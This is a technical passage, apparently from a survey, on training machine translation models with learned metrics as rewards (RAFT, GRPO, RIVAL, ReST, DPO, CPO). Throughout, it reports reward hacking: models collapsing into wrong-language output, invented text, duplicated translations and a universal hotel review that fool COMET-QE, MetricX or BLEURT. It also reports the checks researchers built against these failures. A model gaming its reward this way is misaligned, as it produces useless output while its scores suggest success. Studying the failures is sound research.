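Ramos and colleagues timed PPO training and reranking on a single RTX A6000 graphics card, with COMET as the metric. Training the German WMT model with PPO took 288 minutes. Translating its 2,999 test sentences took 5 minutes with ordinary beam search and 183 minutes with reranking, so reranking added 178 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds per sentence. PPO therefore costs as much time as reranking

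$$\frac{288}{178/2999}\approx 4{,}850$$

sentences. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | PPO training (minutes) | Extra reranking time per sentence (seconds) | Break-even point (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16 German | 288 | 3.6 | 4,850 |
| WMT15 French | 242 | 1.9 | 7,720 |
| IWSLT German | 354 | 3.3 | 6,470 |
| IWSLT French | 403 | 4.3 | 5,690 |

A busy translation service soon exceeds these numbers. At the German rate, reranking a million sentences would add about 41 days of computing on one such card, while the PPO model translates as fast as the model it started from.

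The calculation counts only the final PPO run. A developer who needs ten runs to find good settings would break even at about 48,500 German sentences instead. Supervised fine-tuning and filtering don't affect the comparison, because PPO and reranking both started from the same fine-tuned model. Batching and faster hardware could change the figures in either direction.

MBR decoding took only slightly longer than reranking on the German test set (212 minutes compared with 183) despite the many extra comparisons, so most of the time must go into steps that the two methods share, mainly generating 100 candidates. A developer with enough computing time for COMET-QE reranking usually has enough for MBR decoding, which had better BLEURT scores on three of the four datasets and tied on the fourth.

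## Reward-ranked fine-tuning with COMET-QE, and how it collapses

Ramos et al. used COMET-QE as a reward for PPO and saw modest gains without a collapse. He et al. used it for reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), and in some runs the translation model became almost useless while its reward kept rising. They traced the collapse to a few kinds of error that COMET-QE scores too highly. Checking each output's length and language prevented most of the damage.

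### Twelve training runs

The team started from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mainly on English text, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model that covers 200 languages. They first trained both with supervised fine-tuning on translated sentence pairs, then applied RAFT using only source sentences.

The high-resource setting covered English–German and English–Chinese in both directions, with 2 million sentence pairs for the supervised stage. The low-resource setting covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech in both directions, with 200,000 pairs. In each setting a single model learned all four directions, so it had to distinguish three target languages.

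Each round of RAFT used 1,024 source sentences with 8 candidates each. Training ran for 10 rounds with LLaMA and 20 with NLLB. Each run used one of three metrics as the reward: the DA or MQM checkpoint of COMET-QE (COMET-QE-DA and COMET-QE-MQM below), or UniTE-MUP, which can work with or without a reference and here scored candidates against the source alone. With two models and two language settings, this makes twelve runs.

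### How a rare error takes over

The collapse starts from scoring errors like the one on the whisky heading, where COMET-QE-DA scored the invented drinking rules (5.60) and the German version (4.58) above the correct translation (2.84). If one of the 8 candidates contains the invented rules, RAFT trains on it, which makes all its tokens more probable, including those after the point where the heading should have ended. The model can then also add invented text when translating other sentences, so more of them have such a candidate in the next round.

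Suppose an error appears in one sample out of 1,000 and always gets the highest score. The chance that at least one of 8 candidates contains it is $1-0.999^8$, or 0.8%. If the model fitted the selected examples perfectly, the error rate would be 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four.

Real training is slower because the model only partly fits each small batch, but He and colleagues measured a similar curve. Length and language errors could stay rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surge. A developer who inspected a few dozen early outputs would probably have found nothing wrong. Monitoring the reward would not have helped either, because each bad output scores higher than the correct one it replaces.

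The errors fell into three groups: translations that were far too long or too short (including repetitive ones), translations into the wrong language (including copies of the source), and hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source. The wrong-language errors occur because COMET-QE doesn't receive the requested language as input, and its multilingual encoder is designed to ignore differences between languages.

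With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT on the development data fell while the reward rose in three of the four runs. In two of those runs, BLEURT improved before it fell, so stopping early would have kept a good model. In the third, BLEURT fell from the start.

### The worst COMET-QE run

The largest drop with a COMET-QE reward came from NLLB on the low-resource languages with COMET-QE-DA. Average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while average COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. The scores for each direction, before and after RAFT, show where the two metrics disagreed:

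| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

English to Ukrainian improved on all three metrics. The other three directions collapsed to chrF scores near 10, which means their outputs shared hardly any character sequences with the references. COMET fell in two of these directions but rose by 16.5 points for Czech to Ukrainian, and that one gain raised the average.

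When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors. They suspect COMET missed these errors because it is so similar to COMET-QE. A developer who tracked only the reward and average COMET would have concluded that training was going well.

### RAFT+ rejects suspicious outputs

The repair, called RAFT+, changes the reward before ranking:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if the length ratio } |y|/|x| \text{ is outside } [L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

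An off-the-shelf language detector checks the language. For each language pair, the interval $[L,U]$ covers the most common half of the length ratios in the supervised training data. This rule would reject about half of the human translations in that data, but RAFT can be this strict because it needs only one acceptable candidate out of 8.

The table shows average BLEURT on the test sets. Each cell under a reward gives the result for plain RAFT and then for RAFT+:

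| Model and languages | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| LLaMA, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

RAFT+ beat plain RAFT in ten of the twelve runs, and it gained more than 6 points in each of the three low-resource NLLB runs that collapsed under RAFT. In the COMET-QE-DA run from the previous table, average chrF was initially 39.5, fell to 20.7 with RAFT, and rose to 49.8 with RAFT+. The improvement in BLEURT is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of that metric.

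One run, high-resource NLLB with UniTE-MUP as the reward, fell from 61.2 to 60.5 even with the length and language checks. He et al. suspect errors unrelated to length or language. For example, a fluent hallucination of normal length in the right language passes both checks. Language detectors are also unreliable for very small languages.

Some of the gains came from improving weak starting models. NLLB's chrF for Chinese to English was only 15.2 after the supervised stage. With COMET-QE-MQM, RAFT+ raised BLEURT by 14.5 points in that direction and 19.3 points from German to English, but lowered it slightly in both directions from English. The four directions share one model, and training seems to have favoured the ones where reward was easiest to gain. The best WMT22 systems averaged 73.4 for the high-resource languages and 79.1 for the low-resource ones, and every RAFT+ average was below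 the corresponding figure.

The MQM checkpoint of COMET-QE worked better in the high-resource language setting, while the DA checkpoint was at least slightly better in the low-resource one.

Professional translators also compared RAFT+ with the supervised LLaMA model on translation between English and Chinese. They judged RAFT+ better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Both figures include ties, so they show only that RAFT+ seldom made a translation worse. The translators didn't evaluate plain RAFT or any low-resource language, so the evidence for the collapse and its repair in those languages comes from automatic metrics.

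### 10,000 sentences against 3 million pairs

RAFT+ with LLaMA used about 10,000 source sentences (10 rounds of 1,024). For comparison, He and colleagues continued the supervised training of the low-resource model on up to 3 million more sentence pairs from WikiMatrix, a collection automatically extracted from Wikipedia. They removed pairs with length or language errors and tried both full fine-tuning and training a small LoRA adapter. The extra data did not consistently improve the model, and RAFT+ did markedly better.

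However, He and colleagues think the crawled pairs were probably of low quality, so the experiment doesn't show that 10,000 source sentences are more useful than 3 million good translations. Filtering the same data with COMET-QE, which worked well for Ramos and colleagues, would have made the comparison fairer. RAFT+ was also supervised indirectly by the human ratings used to train COMET-QE, and it required generating and scoring about 82,000 candidates.

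RAFT+ trained only on the model's own outputs, so it can only build on translations that the model already produces occasionally. In the high-resource setting with COMET-QE-MQM, larger NLLB models improved more. A 600-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 80 million sentence pairs didn't improve at all.

### Other training algorithms

He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training (MRT), an older method that learns from all the candidates instead of just the best. For a set $S$ of sampled candidates, it minimises

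$$\sum_{y\in S}\tilde P(y|x)\,\big(1-r(x,y)\big),\qquad \tilde P(y|x)=\frac{p_\theta(y|x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'|x)^{\alpha}}$$

so it shifts probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones. Without the checks, MRT overoptimised as RAFT had. With them, it still didn't converge stably.

MRT multiplies each candidate's score by a probability, so it can't use a penalty of minus infinity as RAFT+ does. The team subtracted 1 from the reward instead. The right size for such a penalty depends on the metric: in the whisky example, subtracting 1 from 5.60 would leave the invented rules well ahead of the correct translation. (The MRT runs used the MQM checkpoint, whose scale is different.)

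They didn't try PPO because it needs a lot of memory and has many settings, so their results don't show whether it would have collapsed too. Ramos and colleagues saw no collapse with PPO, but they trained on well-resourced languages and used beam-search outputs, which seldom include rare errors. Their KL penalty may also have helped.

MRT can also exploit other metrics. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it to train translation models on several metrics in turn. With BLEURT as the reward for English to German, the model learned to output the same German review of a hotel's location and helpful staff for unrelated source sentences. Two versions of this review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the outputs on a test set of 3,003 sentences. BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.90 even when the reference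 was just the letter "a".

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to generate. Training then reinforced them because BLEURT scored them highly. This failure didn't occur with BLEURT for translation into English, or with COMET in any direction, although training on COMET always lowered BLEU.

BLEURT was also the main evaluation metric for RAFT+, but RAFT+ did not train on it, so training did not directly push the model to exploit BLEURT's weaknesses. The chrF scores also show the collapse and the recovery.

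### WALAR checks the content as well

A length rule can't detect whether a translation of normal length covers the source. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, developed a reward called WALAR that checks coverage word by word. WALAR starts from MetricX-24, a newer and stronger metric than COMET-QE, with the sign flipped so that scores run from −25 to 0.

MetricX has similar weaknesses. In one English-to-Chinese example, the source sentence was about the founder of the company Ring. MetricX gave −3.59 to a Japanese translation and −0.66, a nearly perfect score, to an English paraphrase that didn't translate the source.

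A small model with 500 million parameters learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice. MetricX accepts either a source and a translation, or a source, a translation and a reference, all joined into one input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. After training on MetricX alone, the small model repeated its translation in every output. The larger models in the study didn't do this.

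WALAR uses the reward

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To compute $F_1$, a multilingual embedding model links source words to translation words with similar meanings in context. Recall is the number of links divided by the number of source words, and precision is the number of links divided by the number of translation words. Suppose a source sentence and its translation have ten words each, with eight links. Both measures are 0.8, so the bonus is 16 points. If the model adds ten invented words to the translation, precision falls to 0.4 and $F_1$ to 0.53, which reduces the bonus to 10.7. This 5.3-point drop is about the same as the MQM penalty for a major error.

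A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so word alignment alone does not penalize copying. WALAR therefore also detects mixed-language text and removes the foreign segments before it checks the language and aligns the words.

Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 254,000 source sentences covering 1,016 translation directions. They tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual language model, across 1,414 directions. In this table spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in any language into pieces with one shared tokenizer, and translations in the wrong language get the lowest possible xCOMET score:

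| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

With MetricX alone, GRPO collapsed at least as badly as RAFT had with COMET-QE. The KL penalty, with a small weight of 0.01, didn't prevent the collapse. The language check fixed the most visible error but left the translations too long, with a lower spBLEU than before training. xCOMET still ranked this version slightly above the one trained with the full reward, so, much like MetricX, it seems not to penalize padding.

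Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU on development data from 12.9 to 19.7 but lowered the xCOMET score from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, spBLEU fell to 16.7. The team chose 20 based on spBLEU because they expected training to inflate the neural metrics.

WALAR raised Google's Gemini 3 Flash's average score for the translations, given on a scale of 0 to 100 with access to the reference, from 57.3 to 67.0. Native speakers preferred the WALAR translations in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and the original model's in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%.

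The other two models gained less, with spBLEU rising from 13.8 to 14.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 16.0 to 17.0 for TranslateGemma-4B. The much smaller NLLB-200-1.3B, released in 2022, still had a higher spBLEU (24.3) than any of the WALAR models. Training left out target languages that MetricX doesn't support and, apart from Chinese, those written without spaces between words.

### GRPO and ranked fine-tuning with the same repaired reward

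Liu and colleagues also used the WALAR reward for a single round of ranked fine-tuning of LLaMAX, with 32 candidates per sentence:

| Training | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 65.0 | −7.4 |
| One round of ranked fine-tuning | 18.8 | 67.3 | −6.7 |
| GRPO | 19.5 | 71.3 | −5.4 |

GRPO did better on all three metrics. Ranked fine-tuning achieved 70% of GRPO's gain on spBLEU but only 36% on xCOMET. spBLEU is probably the better guide, because GRPO optimised MetricX more strongly and xCOMET misses some of the same errors as MetricX. Ranked fine-tuning ran for only one round, with no fresh samples from the improved model, and more rounds might have narrowed the gap. Neither method collapsed, which suggests that repairing the reward mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms.

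A simpler repair is to add BLEU to the reward. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO to reason before they translate. The models raised their semantic scores by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. When the reward combined COMET with BLEU, both scores rose together at two model sizes. This is weak evidence of better translations, since both scores were part of the reward. BLEU also requires a human reference for every training sentence.

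### RIVAL updates the reward model during training

Length, language and alignment checks catch only the errors that developers anticipate. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs so that it can learn to recognise new errors as they appear.

Their task was to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. They first trained a fixed reward model to score translations from OpenAI's GPT-4o above those from Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and it did so in 99.5% of pairs. But when they used it as the reward in GRPO, Qwen began to invent content that wasn't in the subtitles. Its reward rose steadily, yet it ended up worse than a model fine-tuned on the GPT-4o translations.

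The high accuracy was misleading because the reward model had only learned to recognise the original Qwen's weaknesses. As Qwen changed, its outputs looked less and less like the bad examples in the training data. GPT-4o's ratings showed Qwen catching up at first, then falling behind again.

RIVAL treats training as a contest between the reward model $r_\phi$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}[r_\phi(x,y)]$$

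where "strong" stands for translations by a better model or a human. In each round, the current policy translates a set of sentences, and the reward model trains to score the strong translations higher than these. Then the reward model stays fixed while GRPO trains the policy to score higher. The reward model also sees some outputs from earlier rounds, which helps it remember old errors.

On subtitles, GPT-4o rated the translations on four criteria, each from 1 to 4. The average was 3.13 for the original Qwen and 3.46 after supervised fine-tuning. RIVAL reached 3.26 after its first round and 3.68 after its second, then fell to 3.53 after its third, even though COMETKiwi rose from 66.27 to 66.49 in that round. Updating the reward model delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4o had also supplied the target translations, although Li and colleagues found that three human raters largely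 agreed with its scores.

For their experiments on WMT data, they added a second output to the reward model that predicts the BLEU score of a translation without seeing the reference. This kept the policy closer to the wording of the references. For English to Chinese, the results after each round were:

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 |
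| RIVAL without BLEU prediction, rounds 1 to 3 | 33.34, 31.74, 30.14 | 69.64, 70.83, 71.91 |
| RIVAL with BLEU prediction, rounds 1 to 3 | 34.76, 38.62, 39.39 | 69.12, 69.72, 72.60 |

Without the prediction, BLEU fell in every round after the first while COMETKiwi rose, which could mean either that the translations became freer or that overoptimisation had begun. With the prediction, both scores rose and ended slightly above those from supervised fine-tuning.

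The model lost some ability in languages it was not trained on. BLEU for English-to-German translation fell from 27.23 to 25.25 after three rounds with BLEU prediction, though supervised fine-tuning lowered it more, to 22.16. Li and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, which may have made the decline worse.

RIVAL also takes a lot of compute. Its reward model has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the policy, and was trained on 64 processors. RIVAL also needs strong translations, so it loses one of the main advantages of COMET-QE. The reward model always learns to prefer the strong translation, even when the policy's is better, which should happen more often as the policy improves.

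### When GRPO magnifies tiny differences

A run can also collapse because the reward no longer distinguishes much between candidates. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB models with GRPO to translate from English into 13 languages. Their reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. With about 1,000 source sentences, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) improved in every language.

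In a longer run of 10,000 steps, however, the score for Tibetan fell from about 23 to below 2. The candidates for each sentence had begun to receive almost the same reward, and GRPO's normalisation turned the negligible differences into large updates. The program added 0.0001 to the standard deviation as a safeguard, but this is often too small to help. If half the candidates score 0.0005 above the average and half 0.0005 below, their advantages are still +0.83 and −0.83.

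The remaining gains varied in value. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, where the smaller model gained 3.9 points of chrF++, they preferred the GRPO translation in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the gains were 0.4 to 2 points, they had no significant preference. In Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.1 points of chrF++ but lost 0.006 on COMET-22. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, though a change this small could also be noise.

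They recommend checking the model regularly on held-out data and keeping the best version. For Tibetan, this preserved a gain of 3 points. Choosing that version by chrF++ requires some human translations in each language, even if the training uses none.

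## Fine-tuning on the best of many samples instead of selecting at run time

Reranking slows down every request, and repeated rounds of RAFT can make a rare error common. A developer can reduce both problems by doing the selection once, before the system is deployed. The model generates many candidates for each sentence in a fixed set, a metric picks the best one for each, and the model trains on the selected candidates. RAFT repeats this process with fresh samples.

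In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of this approach, mainly on English-to-German translation. QE fine-tuning generates 256 samples for each source sentence and trains the model on the one that scores highest on the reference-free metric MetricX-XXL-QE. MBR fine-tuning instead trains it on the sample that MBR decoding with BLEURT selects from the same 256. The fine-tuned model then translates with ordinary beam search, so it is as fast as before.

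### What the model learns from its own best translations

The translation model had 375 million parameters, and its original training data contained 89.4 million sentences. For fine-tuning, the team used 30,426 sentences from old WMT test sets, which come with good human translations, so the team could directly compare human and machine-made targets. The team also used 200,000 untranslated English sentences from the web.

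The main evaluation metric was COMET20, an older version of COMET, because selecting with MetricX or BLEURT inflates scores on those metrics. COMET20 was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT, so its scores may still be biased towards the MBR models.

| English to German | COMET20 |
|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 |
| Base model, MBR decoding | 59.35 |
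| Fine-tuned on its own beam search outputs (30,426 sentences) | 57.08 |
| MBR fine-tuning (30,426 sentences) | 58.02 |
| QE fine-tuning (30,426 sentences) | 59.63 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations (30,426 sentences) | 60.95 |
| MBR fine-tuning (200,000 web sentences) | 59.94 |
| QE fine-tuning (200,000 web sentences) | 60.49 |

Training on plain beam search outputs made the model worse, so the gains come from the selection and not from the extra training.

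The QE fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than reranking, although it generates only one translation per sentence. But this depends on the metric. On MetricX-XXL, which is closely related to the metric used for selection, reranking raised the score from 80.52 to 82.92, while fine-tuning raised it only to 81.25. Reranking also scored higher on BLEURT, while fine-tuning scored higher on chrF. One possible explanation is that the model learns what thousands of selected translations have in common, but not the quirks that made MetricX overrate a particular candidate.

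Human translations were still the better training data for English to German. QE fine-tuning on about 30,000 sentences worked about as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 human translations, which gave a COMET20 score of 59.60. QE fine-tuning did better in two other directions. From German to English, it scored 55.10 and human translations scored 54.15. From English to Japanese, where the fine-tuning set had only 1,000 sentences, the scores were 51.39 and 50.96, up from 47.04 for the base model. QE fine-tuning on 200,000 web sentences raised the Japanese score to 53.73. The method is therefore most useful where human translations are scarce but source sentences are plentiful.

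### What professional translators thought

Nine professional translators marked errors in the outputs of five German systems, using MQM:

| English to German | COMET20 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | 1.289 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Human translations, then QE fine-tuning on its own outputs | 61.11 | 1.099 |
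| Human translations, then QE fine-tuning on PaLM-2's outputs | 62.35 | 1.085 |

COMET20 and the translators' MQM scores put the five systems in the same order but differed on the size of the gaps between them. Adding QE fine-tuning on the model's own outputs improved COMET20 by only 0.16, which was not statistically significant, while the MQM penalty fell by 7%. Switching to a stronger teacher, Google's large language model PaLM-2, added another 1.24 points of COMET20 but improved MQM by only 0.014, too little to show that the stronger teacher helped.

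The translators did not rate a model that had only QE fine-tuning. Their scores support QE fine-tuning as an addition to training on human translations, but do not show whether it can match reranking when both start from the same base model.

### Better selection or a better teacher?

A model trained on PaLM-2's best outputs benefits from both the selection and the stronger teacher. To separate these effects, we can compare models trained on the same 200,000 sentences. They all started from the model fine-tuned on human translations, which scored 60.95 on COMET20:

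| How the training target was chosen | Its own outputs | PaLM-2's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No metric (beam or greedy search) | 60.06 | 61.61 |
| Best of 256 by MetricX-XXL-QE | 61.11 | 62.35 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 61.49 | 63.62 |

QE selection added 1.05 points with the model's own outputs and 0.74 with PaLM-2's. Switching the teacher to PaLM-2 added 1.24 to 2.13 points, depending on the row, so the teacher mattered more than QE selection on this metric. Finkelstein and colleagues had also fine-tuned PaLM-2 on the human translations, so its outputs passed on some of what it had learned from them.

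PaLM-2's own reranked translations scored only 60.86 on COMET20, below the 63.23 of its greedy ones, yet the smaller model learned more from the reranked set. This fits the idea that fine-tuning averages out some selection errors, although COMET20 may also have scored the reranked translations too low.

MBR fine-tuning gave the best scores with the PaLM-2 teacher, but it took far more computation than QE fine-tuning. MBR scoring of the candidates for 200,000 sentences took 5.1 hours on 5,000 of Google's TPUv4 chips, while QE scoring took 7.3 hours on 32 older-generation chips. Developers can probably reduce the computation for QE scoring further, since QE fine-tuning worked as well with 32 candidates per sentence as with 256.

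A second round of QE fine-tuning lowered COMET20 from 59.63 to 58.06. MetricX-XXL also fell, from 81.25 to 80.48, whereas in ordinary overoptimisation the reward keeps rising. Both rounds used the same 30,426 sentences, so the model may have overfitted to them. Ten or more rounds of RAFT often helped in experiments by He and colleagues, who trained on a new batch in each round.

### ReST keeps every sample above a rising threshold

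Keeping only the best candidate wastes the other good ones. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, developed at Google DeepMind, uses them in two nested loops:

1. In a Grow step, the current model generates many translations of each source sentence, and a reference-free version of MetricX scores them all.
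2. In an Improve step, the model trains on every translation that scores above a threshold.
3. The threshold rises, and the improved model trains on the smaller set that remains. After several Improve steps, the next Grow step generates new samples.

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the longest schedule of thresholds rose from 0.7 to 0.99. Each round of sampling, which takes a lot of compute, thus provides data for several rounds of training. The training data also includes the original human translations that pass the threshold, which keeps the model from drifting too far.

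Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step. The simplified version of ReST in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), designed for mathematics and code, also alternates one Grow step with one Improve step.

To keep difficult sentences in the training data, the team also tried setting the cutoff relative to the other candidates for the same sentence. The results were similar, so losing difficult sentences to the fixed threshold seems to have mattered little on their data.

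They compared ReST with PPO on a small German-to-English dataset, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Average reward | Samples generated |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps each | 83.1 | 32 million |

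PPO also lost nearly 8 BLEU points, while BLEU did not change under ReST. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that PPO was exploiting the reward model, but exploitation should raise the reward, and PPO raised it by only 0.7 points, so the run may simply have gone badly. Ramos and colleagues' PPO models, trained with a different metric and mostly on larger datasets, improved without such a loss, so this result is weak evidence against PPO in general.

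Part of ReST's gain may also come from less random output. The rewards in the table are averages over sampled translations, and a model trained on its own likely outputs produces fewer unlikely ones. This would explain why ReST gained a full point without any filtering, since its samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8. The much larger gains after the Improve steps do require the metric.

Human raters compared several versions of ReST with the supervised model, scoring each translation from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but ranked the versions differently from how the reward model's scores ranked them. On the German-to-English data, a second Grow step raised the reward by 5.3 points, but human scores were higher after one step than after two.

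The reward model had learned mostly from good translations and was unreliable on poor ones. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings of the latest model's outputs and updating the reward model between Grow steps, but did not test this.

### Learning from the rejected samples

QE fine-tuning, RAFT and ReST all discard the low-scoring candidates, whereas preference optimisation uses them as examples of what to avoid. It trains on pairs of a preferred translation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, which can be obtained by ranking the candidates with a metric.

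The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023. It starts from the formula for $p^*$, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Rearranged to give the reward, the formula becomes

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z$$

Since the Bradley–Terry model compares rewards for the same input, the unknown $Z$ cancels out. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training gives a loss without any explicit reward:

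$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

A developer can minimise this loss like any supervised loss, without a critic and without sampling during training. The preference pairs can also come from MBR decoding. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies DPO to a model that marks translation errors, using the candidate that MBR decoding ranks highest as the preferred output and the one it ranks lowest as the rejected output.

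Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, changed the loss in two ways. They removed the starting model $p_0$, which saves memory and time, and added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)-\log p_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The added fine-tuning term keeps training from reducing the preference term at the expense of the best candidate. In the four-translation example, D is the best candidate, with a probability of 0.10, and C the worst, with 0.20. Suppose training lowers D to 0.05 and C to 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, the preference term improves from 0.728 to 0.648 even though D is now half as likely. The fine-tuning term rises from 2.30 to 3.00, so the total loss increases.

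Xu and colleagues tested contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) on ALMA-13B, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten directions, they collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA itself. Two large QE metrics, xCOMET and a 10-billion-parameter COMETKiwi called KIWI-XXL, scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. These are the average KIWI-XXL scores:

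| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

SFT and CPO used the same preferred translations, including those from GPT-4, so the stronger teacher can't explain the 3.3-point difference between the two methods when translating from English. The rejected translations must have helped, at least on this metric.

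The choice of rejected translations also mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translations in which words had been randomly deleted or swapped, the score for translation from English reached only 83.13. A competent model seldom makes such crude errors, so it gains little from learning to avoid them and learns more from rejecting a fluent translation that leaves out a detail.

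*Tower+* (2025) also reports that DPO improved translation little, if at all, over SFT, and that a weighted variant worked better. Its preference pairs came from a general reward model and from professional linguists. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding the fine-tuning term to DPO helped significantly, so that term probably explains much of CPO's advantage.

Four bilingual raters compared ALMA before and after CPO on 400 Chinese-to-English sentences. The average score rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. The translation after CPO was better in 37.5% of cases and worse in 22.2%. The raters did not score the SFT model, so the comparison shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the rejected translations contributed.

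### Why CPO can improve one metric and damage another

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the comparison between CPO and SFT with the same model and source sentences, and varied where the candidates came from. These are results for translation from English, with the reference-free version of xCOMET choosing the pairs:

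| Training | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO on ALMA's own samples | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| The same, with better-chosen pairs | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

CPO beat SFT on the metric used to choose the pairs, but it lowered chrF by 1.8 points, while SFT raised it. Both methods raised chrF by about the same amount for translation into English.

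The human translations in the candidate pool seem to cause the drop. Without them, chrF rose, but most of the COMETKiwi gain disappeared. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always treated the human translation as preferred, CPO lowered chrF to 39.81 and xCOMET to 86.97. SFT on the same preferred translations still improved both metrics.

Using chrF itself to choose the pairs gave an even odder result. chrF always ranked the human translation first, since it measures similarity to that translation, but training on these preferences lowered chrF to 42.50. Human translations may differ from machine translations in style as well as quality. If so, CPO trains the model to avoid anything that resembles machine output, including good wording.

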